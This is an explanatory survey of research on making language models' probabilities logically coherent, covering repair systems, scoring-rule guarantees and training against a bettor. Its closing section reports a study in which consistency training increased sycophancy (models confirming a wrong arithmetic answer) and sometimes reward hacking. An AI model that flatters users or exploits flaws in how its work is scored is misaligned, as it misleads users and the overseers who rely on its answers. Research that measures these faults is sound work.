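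Some kinds of incoherence guarantee miscalibration. Suppose a model gives probabilities to a thousand claims and their negations, and the average is 0.55. Exactly half of these statements are true, so the model's probabilities are 0.05 too high on average, and we can know this without checking any facts. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops bounds on calibration error from logical relations and reports that none of the earlier work it reviews had bounded calibration error by incoherence in general. Not every kind of incoherence guarantees miscalibration, since the model whose English and French answers contradicted each other was still perfectly calibrated.

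## Can incoherent answers be repaired or blocked after the model has produced them?

A separate program can repair or block contradictory answers without changing the model. It collects the model's answers to a set of related questions and uses a list of the logical relations between them, for example that two of the claims can't both be true. If the answers are yes or no, the program looks for the set that breaks the fewest relations while changing the model's answers as little as possible. If they are probabilities, it replaces them with the nearest coherent set. It can also withhold the conflicting answers without changing any.

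### Changing yes/no answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system of this kind around Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked Macaw yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants, such as whether a poodle has a tail, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also collected 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish", and gave each rule a weight. A weighted MaxSAT solver then marked every sentence true or false to minimize the total penalty, which is the sum of the weights of the broken rules and Macaw's confidence in each overturned answer.

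Suppose Macaw answers with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog and with confidence 0.6 that it has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule and costs 0.8. Denying that a poodle is a dog costs 0.9, and accepting that it has a tail costs 0.6. The solver therefore gives the poodle a tail. (The real system also rescales the confidences to make them comparable with the weights.)

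By the end of the experiment, the solver had raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5 to 96.0 per cent. It had also raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of accepted sentences that are true with the share of true sentences that the system accepts. Reminding Macaw of relevant stored answers before each new question brought the share of rules obeyed to 97.0 per cent and F1 to 86.6.

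Coherence alone doesn't explain such a large gain in accuracy. A rule such as "dogs have tails" states a fact about dogs, so the rules added knowledge as well as consistency. Kassner and colleagues also labelled only some of the sentences by hand and used the same rules to work out the other labels, so answers that obeyed the rules were likely to match the labels. Finally, Macaw's errors were mostly false sentences that it accepted. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true sentences, but only about 54 per cent of the sentences it accepted were true. Rules that say one kind of thing can't also be another are well suited to correcting such errors, which included accepting that a poodle is a bathroom.

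For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It had also answered that a pine is a tree, so dropping "plant" would have broken further rules, and the solver dropped "vertebrate" instead. But weighing rules in this way can also introduce errors. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked such properties to cats, and together they outweighed a strong rule implying that a rat is not a cat. The solver concluded that a rat is a cat, which made the answers more consistent but less accurate.

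The rules spread whatever information the system already has, including errors. When people corrected an average of six wrong answers after the first tenth of the questions, final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points more than the corrections accounted for. But when the system fed Macaw its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

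### Finding the relations automatically

BeliefBank depended on rules that people had collected in advance. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) instead found relations between statements with a second model, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question from the main model and picks one. It scores a combination of answers by multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), that the main model gives each chosen answer. For every relation that the combination breaks, it also multiplies the score by one minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

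In one of their examples, the main model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose its probabilities are 0.6 for Tbilisi and 0.4 for Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan, and 0.9 for Tbilisi and 0.1 for Batumi as the capital of Georgia. Suppose also that the second model gives a probability of 0.9 that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both.

| Capital of Afghanistan | Capital of Georgia | Score |
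|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 = 6 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.17 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.67 × 0.11 = 0.07 |

ConCoRD correctly picks the second row, but only because the model was more confident in Tbilisi for Georgia than for Afghanistan. If the model had given Tbilisi 0.9 for Afghanistan and 0.6 for Georgia, ConCoRD would have picked Tbilisi for Afghanistan and Batumi for Georgia. That would have removed the contradiction but made both answers wrong instead of one.

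On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. The larger model improved by similar amounts. When ConCoRD used the human-collected rules instead of the estimated relations, the smaller model's consistency was higher, at 0.934, but its F1 was lower, at 0.862. ConCoRD also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by 5 percentage points.

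Mitchell and colleagues also had to guard against an effect like the one that turned the rat into a cat. A claim such as "a sparrow is a bird" entails many others, and a few wrong answers about those can overturn it even if most are right. They scored combinations higher when both the claim and its consequence were true, which improved the results. They also used labelled questions to tune how much to trust each of the two models. The best setting varied between tasks, so ConCoRD needs some known answers even though neither model has to be retrained.

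### What adjusting probabilities guarantees

Neither of these systems is guaranteed to improve the answers, because overturning an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one. Adjusting probabilities does guarantee a lower total error whatever the outcome, by Joyce's theorem. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a version of that theorem and showed that no other forecast has a lower total error than a coherent one in every possible outcome.

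Their result covers squared error and every other proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

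Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to claim A and 0.5 to not-A. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the squared errors on A and not-A, in that order, and their sum.

| | Before (0.7 and 0.5) | After (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

We can see why geometrically by drawing the forecast as the point (0.7, 0.5) and the two possible outcomes as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcomes, which form the straight line between them. The original forecast lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). The move to that point is perpendicular to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome is the squared length of the move plus the squared distance from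 the new point to that outcome. Moving to the line removes the first part, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whichever outcome occurs. With more claims, the squared distance to the outcome falls by at least the squared length of the move. For scoring rules other than squared error, the proof uses a different measure of distance.

The gain is guaranteed but small, because it depends on the size of the contradiction rather than the size of the model's error. The adjusted credences still favour A, so the adjustment gives no new information about which claim is true.

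The guarantee also applies only to the total error. If A is true, the error on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error on not-A falls by more. If A is false, the error on not-A rises from 0.25 to 0.36. One of the two answers gets worse in either case, so a user who asked only one question may get a worse answer.

### Do repaired forecasts become more accurate?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that making a particular model more coherent would improve its accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested for both the correlation and the causal effect. They wrote ten checks on forecasts of real events. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. A harder one requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability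 of both A and B.

They measure a violation by the guaranteed gain from trading against an automated market with a logarithmic scoring rule, rather than by the arbitrage profit used earlier. The same gap counts for more when the credences are near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation score 0.010, whereas 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure.

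Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters and found that some checks tracked accuracy much better than others. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 for violations of the check on A and B and 0.60 for violations of the negation check. On questions written from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36.

They then built ArbitrageForecaster, which tries to repair a model's forecasts. Given a question, it generates a related one, such as the negation, and asks the model to forecast both. It then calculates the coherent forecasts that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed gain, and returns the one for the original question. It can also repeat the procedure on its own output. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds. The evidence check is the weighted-average test described earlier,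 with some other event as the evidence.

| Check used for repair | Failures on that check | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation removed most failures on that check but made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. For example, failures on a check of "A and B" rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The loss of accuracy is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues because the theorem concerns the total error on a question and its negation, while the Brier scores here cover only the original questions. The repaired forecast for A is a compromise between the model's forecast for A and the one implied by its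 forecast for not-A. If the model is worse at forecasting negated questions, the compromise will be worse than the original forecast.

Repairs based on paraphrases and on evidence improved the Brier score by 0.010 and 0.012, respectively. Part of this improvement may come simply from averaging several noisy forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in checks they had not used for the repair. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger forecaster might respond differently. But it shows that a model can become much more coherent on one check while its accuracy falls.

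ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee coherence even on the check it uses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repaired forecast for the first wording combines 0.5 and 0.6 to give about 0.55, and the repaired forecast for the second combines 0.6 and 0.7 to give about 0.65. Two users who word the question differently still get different answers, because the program compares each wording with a different paraphrase.

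More rounds reduce this problem but quickly become expensive. Applying all ten checks once takes 49 model calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini.

### Repairing answers to factual questions

Dragonevskiy tried the same kind of repair on factual questions, as a low-compute baseline to compare with training. He moved a small Qwen model's credences to the nearest coherent ones on 206 pairs of claims. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on pairs of paraphrases.

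A repair of this kind can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If we read any credence above 0.5 as a yes, the model accepts both and gets exactly one right. The repair changes the credences to 0.65 and 0.35, so the model gets both right if the claim is true and both wrong if it is false. The same can happen with paraphrases. If the model gives 0.9 to one wording of a claim and 0.4 to another, it gets one right and one wrong. The repair changes both credences to 0.65, so the model gets both right if the claim is true and both wrong if it is false.

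Accuracy on such conflicting pairs therefore rises only if the answer further from 0.5 is usually right. The model's accuracy on paraphrase pairs was already no better than guessing, so its confidence may have been a poor guide to the right answer. The fall in accuracy may also be due to chance, since it amounts to about seven answers if the pairs were divided evenly between the two types.

The fall in accuracy is consistent with the guarantee about squared error. If the claim with credences of 0.9 and 0.4 is false, the repair lowers the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845 but also reduces the number of right answers from one to zero.

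### Blocking instead of repairing

A coherence filter avoids bad repairs by withholding answers that fail a check, but it may withhold a large share of a model's answers. By the threshold that Paleka and colleagues used, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of pairs from forecasting sites and 52 per cent of pairs from news articles, so a filter with that threshold would have blocked more than half of them. GPT-4o mini failed the check on A and B in 88 per cent of cases. A looser threshold would block fewer answers but let larger contradictions through.

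Blocking two unhedged answers that contradict each other removes at least one error but may also remove a right answer. A filter also lets through any answer that is consistent with the others, even if it is wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who assigns 50 per cent to every question would pass the negation, paraphrase and evidence checks.

### Why no check is complete

A complete check was easy in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market tests because every event was a combination of the same four ranges, so there were only four possible outcomes no matter how many events they asked about. Forecasts over four days have 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, which is still a small number, but 30 unrelated yes/no claims have more than a billion possible combinations of true and false. The linear program in *Revealed Rationality* runs in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and events,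 but each new claim can double the number of outcomes.

For arbitrary sets of logically related claims, checking whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. If they are coherent, there is a short proof that a computer can verify quickly, but no known method always finds such a proof in a reasonable time. The problem is hard even when every claim has a probability of 1, because the credences are then coherent only if all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

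This limit applies to the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Finding the best repair in BeliefBank is also hard in general, yet the solver handled thousands of simple sentences. For ordinary questions, the harder step is often working out the logical relations.

Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write related questions and another model call to reject pairs that weren't related in the intended way. One example pair in their instructions is whether at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and whether Asia will have at least three billion residents by then. A yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world has at least six billion people. Dragonevskiy had similar trouble with sentences of the form "if A, then B". In textbook logic, such a sentence is true whenever A is false, but people don't normally use it that way. Under the textbook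 reading, the median profit a bettor could guarantee on these sentences was 0.345 to 0.500, depending on the model. Dragonevskiy treats these figures as unreliable because the models may have been using "if" in the ordinary way.

The result also depends on which questions the program sends to the model. With credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A, the repaired credence in A is 0.6. If the program also sends a paraphrase of A and gets 0.9, the three answers imply probabilities for A of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The nearest coherent credence is their average, 0.7, so the repair leaves the original answer unchanged. The program could always add another paraphrase or consequence of A, and logic alone doesn't determine when it should stop.

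### What partial checks still guarantee

A program can instead check small groups of claims, such as pairs or triples. Dragonevskiy shows that for groups of a fixed size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A thousand claims still contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, but the program needs to check only the groups with a known logical relation.

Any Dutch book against a small group of credences is also a Dutch book against the whole set, so the arbitrage profit from small groups is a lower bound on the profit from the whole set. But a model can pass every small check and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three rival candidates a 0.4 chance of winning an election. Any two of these credences add up to 0.8, so no pair is incoherent. But all three add up to 1.2. If a bettor sells the model a third of a bet on each candidate, where a full bet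 pays 1 if that candidate wins, the bettor collects 0.4 and pays out at most a third, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.067.

Dragonevskiy also extends the guarantee of Predd and colleagues to partial checks. Moving credences to the nearest set that satisfies only the local constraints still lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. The geometric argument carries over because every possible outcome satisfies the local constraints. "Nearest" has to mean the smallest sum of squared changes, whereas the arbitrage profit calculation minimizes the largest single change. The two methods give the same answer for a claim and its negation, or for two paraphrases, but they can differ in larger groups.

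The guarantee also fails if a constraint is false. Suppose a program treats "Will courts block these voting restrictions?" and "Will courts strike down these voting restrictions?" as equivalent, and a model gives 70 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. Forcing the answers to agree would make both 65 per cent. If a court then blocked the restrictions temporarily without striking them down, the repair would have increased the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.545.

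## Can training make a model's beliefs coherent?

Repairs and filters leave the model unchanged, so it will contradict itself again the next time someone asks. Training might prevent the contradictions, but ordinary training isn't designed to. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next token in a text, and later training rewards each response for its own quality. As Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, neither stage compares an answer with the model's answers to related questions.

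A model with correct beliefs about everything would be coherent without being trained for coherence, because truths don't contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues grant that consistency may emerge by itself if the training data cover enough cases. However, Dragonevskiy proves that a model can predict its training text perfectly and still be incoherent.

### Two authors who disagree

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts about a medieval battle. One always says that it took place in spring, and the other always denies it. The first author writes formally 80 per cent of the time and casually the rest of the time, while the second does the reverse. The first author therefore wrote 80 per cent of the formal passages and 20 per cent of the casual ones. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual.

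Within each style the model is coherent, because its credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1. But a bettor can buy the bet at 0.2 in one style, sell it at 0.8 in the other, and keep 0.6 regardless of when the battle took place, or 0.3 per unit staked. In general, if style points to the right author with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ.

More data would not help, since it would only bring the model closer to 0.8 and 0.2. The training objective penalises the coherent alternative of answering 0.5 in both styles. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the text went on to assert. This average is 0.500 for the model that answers 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.693 for the coherent one.

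The objection about asking the model in English and French also applies here, because style is evidence of which author is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies, as before, that a user's phrasing is not evidence of when the battle took place. The model has learned to continue documents, but the user wants an answer about the world.

The reply is weaker when users ask about themselves. Someone who asks about their own "tachycardia" is more likely to have seen a doctor than someone who asks about a racing heart, so the wording is some evidence about their health. Dragonevskiy allows for such cases by requiring equal credences only across phrasings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent.

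The theorem shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee coherence. It doesn't show that this mechanism causes the contradictions seen in chat models, which have had further training. It also doesn't cover contradictions within a single style, such as when a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.3. Dragonevskiy attributes those to limits in how models represent claims, especially negated ones.

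### Rewarding true answers one at a time

Training a model on what is true instead of on what people write improves some kinds of coherence but can make others worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles and on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not consistency.

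They then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks. The average violation fell by 15 per cent, and violations of a check on "A and B" fell by 75 per cent. But violations of the negation check rose by 46 per cent, from 0.043 to 0.063.

Dragonevskiy saw a similar effect when he trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 0.553 to 0.862. The median profit from betting on a claim and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331. A profit of 0.331 means that the model's credences in the claim and its negation add up to about 0.66 more or less than 1.

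### Scoring related answers together

The natural remedy is to add a term to the training objective that compares answers. Pres, Li and colleagues write it as a function φ of two questions and the model's two answers, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the ordinary objective, and λ is the weight given to consistency. A developer can also treat consistency as a strict constraint, or train the model towards the nearest consistent distribution. The latter resembles the repairs described earlier but changes the model itself.

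They argue for this approach on the grounds that recognising a contradiction is easier than knowing the right answer, so another language model can do the checking without being given the correct answers. They also argue that one method could address faults that developers now treat separately. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can be treated as an inconsistency between the answers a model gives to users with different opinions.

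If the added penalty is λ times the arbitrage profit, then at λ = 0.5 the best compromise between prediction and coherence is to answer 0.69 to the formal question and 0.31 to the casual one. With λ at 1.2 or above, the model answers 0.5 to both. Those answers are coherent and fairly summarize an evenly divided literature, but they don't help anyone find out when the battle took place.

### Where the training signal comes from

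The simplest training signal is agreement between paraphrases. It requires only pairs of questions with the same meaning, but it doesn't constrain how the model's credence in a claim relates to its credence in the claim's negation.

Logical rules cover more relations. Calanzone and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained Macaw, the question-answering model used in BeliefBank, with a "semantic loss". In its standard form, this loss is −ln of the probability that the model's answers obey a rule, assuming the answers are independent. Suppose the rule is that dogs have tails, and the model gives 0.9 to "a poodle is a dog" and 0.6 to "a poodle has a tail". The probability of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.36), or about 0.45.

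On entities that did not appear in training, the resulting model was more accurate and more consistent than the original Macaw and than a version corrected with ConCoRD. Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts alone produced a model that tended to label everything "false", because about 90 per cent of the training statements were false. When the training data also included 5 to 10 per cent of the facts that followed from the rules, semantic loss still did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining ones. With more data, the two methods performed about equally well.

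The semantic loss is an inexact measure of coherence because it can penalize coherent credences. For example, credences of 0.5 in "this is a dog" and 0.5 in "this has a tail" are compatible with the rule that dogs have tails, yet they give a loss of 0.29. The model can reduce the loss to zero by becoming certain, for instance that nothing is a dog.

The arbitrage profit avoids this problem because it is zero for every coherent set of probabilities, however uncertain. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews, who also worked on the stock-forecast study, proposes using this profit as a training penalty. The bettor's most profitable bets show which way to move each probability. Training should raise the probability of whatever the bettor bets on and lower the probability of whatever the bettor bets against.

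A search over all possible bets is also a complete test of coherence, unlike a list of separate checks. Andrews would generate the events automatically so that their logical relations are known. He would word each event in several ways and count any contradiction between the model's answers to different wordings as a violation. He would keep the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, within each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

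Andrews extends the idea to decisions with a theorem that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The model repeatedly divides a budget among assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the assets' prices vary between choices. The theorem gives the exact conditions under which one set of beliefs and one attitude to risk could explain all the model's choices. A penalty based on the theorem could therefore target models whose choices don't fit any single set of beliefs, an inconsistency that a check on stated probabilities would miss.

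*Revealed Rationality* cites evidence that training can make a model's beliefs more coherent, though it contains no training experiments. Betz and Richardson (2023) improved the coherence of models trained on synthetic text by training them further on their own output. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a model that follows Bayes' rule, and the gains carried over to new tasks.

### How much incoherence was there to remove?

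Dragonevskiy went further and trained models against a bettor. To see whether the project was worthwhile, he first tested four small models on 600 groups of related claims about real and fictional things. He decided in advance to abandon the project if every model's median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05, and all four medians were.

He accepted that conclusion for his chosen measure, then looked for incoherence that the measure did not detect. He found the largest differences between formats, when he asked about the same claim as a yes/no question in Russian and as a true/false question in English.

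| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between formats | Claims with a between-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means the two credences in the same claim differ by more than 50 percentage points. But the table overstates the contrast, because a minority of large violations raises a mean but can leave a median small. Each format's median also combines easy and hard tests. On negation alone, the smallest model's median profit was 0.472 in Russian and a non-negligible 0.165 in English.

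The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. It was much less coherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, where the median profit from negations and paraphrases was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. It was often nearly certain that a claim and its negation were both true, or that both were false, or it gave nearly opposite answers to two paraphrases. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model being unsure of these facts.

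Low incoherence was not always a good sign either. The 7B model was almost totally confident even about fictional claims that it had no basis for judging. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than fictional ones, as it should be.

These measurements are fragile. In the first run, one answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted many answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run. He also dropped a numbered-choice format from the later comparison because its answers barely correlated with those from the other formats. The two remaining formats differ in both language and answer words, so the results don't show which difference causes the contradictions.

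### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with different random seeds. Each run rewarded correct answers to factual questions and added a penalty equal to the bettor's profit from inconsistencies between claims and their negations and between formats. For a claim A, the negation penalty is |p(A) + p(not-A) − 1|/2.

The bettor's median profit on negations in new material fell from 0.237 to 0.003, and its mean profit between formats fell from 0.099 to 0.043. But the models trained against the bettor were less accurate on questions that required chaining two comparisons, such as whether Ann is taller than Cal if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal. The training included no such questions. These models answered 70 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95 per cent for a control model trained only on facts, and two of the four runs had fallen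 to chance.

Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but only weakly related to whether the claims were true. At least one run avoided both, with a negation profit of 0.006 and 97.5 per cent of the chained questions answered correctly, so training could produce a good solution but didn't do so reliably.

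The penalty itself explains why. Here are some credences that a model might give to a true claim and its negation:

| Credences | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three pairs satisfy the bettor equally well. Two of them are much less accurate than the incoherent pair, and the model can produce them without knowing anything about the claim. The easiest ways for it to become coherent are to commit to nothing or to be consistently wrong. Only a training signal that depends on whether the claim is true can favour the last pair.

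The factual questions in these runs did provide such a signal, but it evidently didn't constrain the credences the bettor was trading on. Pres, Li and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure in their position paper. They warn of "degenerate fixed points", such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and recommend training for consistency only alongside ordinary objectives or with limits on how far the model can drift.

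### Adding an anchor in truth

In his next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on the claims in the bets that he knew to be true or false. He did not apply the penalty to fictional claims, because 0.5 is the honest answer to them. Ten runs with a lower weight on the bettor's profit gave the following averages.

| Measure | Trained on facts only | With bettor and anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
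| Mean profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated, and the other missed the required 85 per cent on chained questions by one point.

The anchor probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Dragonevskiy also began testing the model every 200 steps and keeping the version that did best on a mixture of coherence and accuracy, which could have saved a good version of runs that later collapsed. Four further runs kept the bettor's original weight and were stable on average, so the lower weight wasn't essential. No run used the bettor and the new selection rule without the anchor.

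He did test the reverse, an anchor without a bettor. This cut the median profit on negations to 0.118 but left the profit between formats at 0.137, no better than training on facts alone. So the truth signal didn't make the model answer consistently across formats without the bettor.

Some of the coherence carried over to relations that the bettor never traded on. The model became more coherent about transitive claims, where the credences in "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" limit how low the credence in "A is taller than C" can be. The average profit on these claims was 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 before training and 0.020 after training on facts alone. Since the profit was already small before training, the main benefit was preventing the increase that training on facts alone caused.

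An anchor can also influence claims that have no labels. If training fixes the credence in A near 1 and A implies B, a coherent model must also give B a credence near 1. This works only where claims are logically connected, so knowing every capital city doesn't constrain what a model believes about an obscure poet's birth year.

### Other models and a learned bettor

Dragonevskiy repeated the anchored training on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. The profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2 per cent, against 77.6 per cent in the control runs. Training had used the phrase "it is not the case that", so he also tested "it is false that". With the new phrase, the median profit on negations rose from almost zero to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control model, so the trained model had learned more than a response to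 one phrase.

All these bets came from templates whose logic Dragonevskiy knew. Using free text would require finding the related claims first. To test whether a program could learn to do this, he trained a small network to divide its stakes among four valid bets and four decoys, which might pair a claim with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received prices and surface features such as shared words, but no labels showing which bets were valid. It learned to put 75 per cent of its stakes on valid bets, up from about half. The language model trained against it became as coherent as before, but its accuracy on chained questions fell to 73.5 per cent on average. Picking four valid bets out of eight is far easier than finding them in ordinary writing.

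The same settings failed the stability test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Negation profits fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs dropped to 51 per cent accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the required standard. Two runs with a lower weight on the bettor and two with a higher weight on the anchor avoided both problems. These results are encouraging, but each change was tested only twice and no criteria were set in advance.

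These experiments are the most direct test of whether training against a bettor works, but they come from one unreviewed, single-author preprint. Dragonevskiy kept the preregistration files himself instead of depositing them with an outside registry. The models are small, and the test questions come from the same template families as the training questions.

### Independent evidence from other kinds of consistency

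Nobody else appears to have repeated these experiments on larger models, but other groups have trained models for related kinds of consistency. Kim, Lee and colleagues worked on beliefs that drift as a model answers the same question repeatedly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B so that the average prediction early in a sequence of answers matched the average prediction later on. They used the later predictions as a fixed target, and this loss did not use correct answers.

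The drift fell substantially, including on question sets not used in training, and accuracy stayed close to that of the original models. Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others. On common-sense questions, the trained Llama model had a calibration error of 0.067 with five of its own earlier answers in the prompt, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked directly. On science questions, its error was 0.194 with one earlier answer in the prompt, compared with 0.125 for the original model. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true. If a model's later answers settle on a falsehood, the training moves its first answer towards that falsehood.

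Consistency training can bring a model closer to the truth when one of the two things it compares is already reliable. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to imitate a hundred biased coins from sequences of flips. It imitated them fairly well, but it couldn't report the biases of coins it had seen only through flips. The researchers then rewarded it for reporting a bias that made its own simulated flips likely. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between reported and simulated biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit.

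The model's reports also moved closer to the true biases, reaching an R² of 0.63, although the consistency reward never used the true biases. The reports improved because real flips had already shaped the model's behaviour, and the training changed the reports to match it. If the simulated flips had been wrong, the same reward would have taught the model to report the wrong bias.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of this danger. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have specific faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To induce sycophancy, they used arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18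 is 8 (it is 6).

One of the methods records the model's internal activations on a plain prompt and trains the model to have similar activations when the prompt contains a misleading cue. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the model's work is scored) in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy in about 90 per cent of runs, by an average of 19 points. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the 174 sycophancy runs.

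Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied widely. However, training the models on their own answers without selecting for consistency also reduced reward hacking somewhat, and it left sycophancy almost unchanged. Some of the drop in reward hacking therefore came from the extra training itself, while the rise in sycophancy seems to be specific to the consistency methods.

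The effect on sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Among the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the versions that had only been pretrained and left it almost unchanged in those already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani could do only one run per setting for the 70-billion-parameter models. In those runs, consistency training increased reward hacking instead of reducing it, so results from small models may not hold for large ones.

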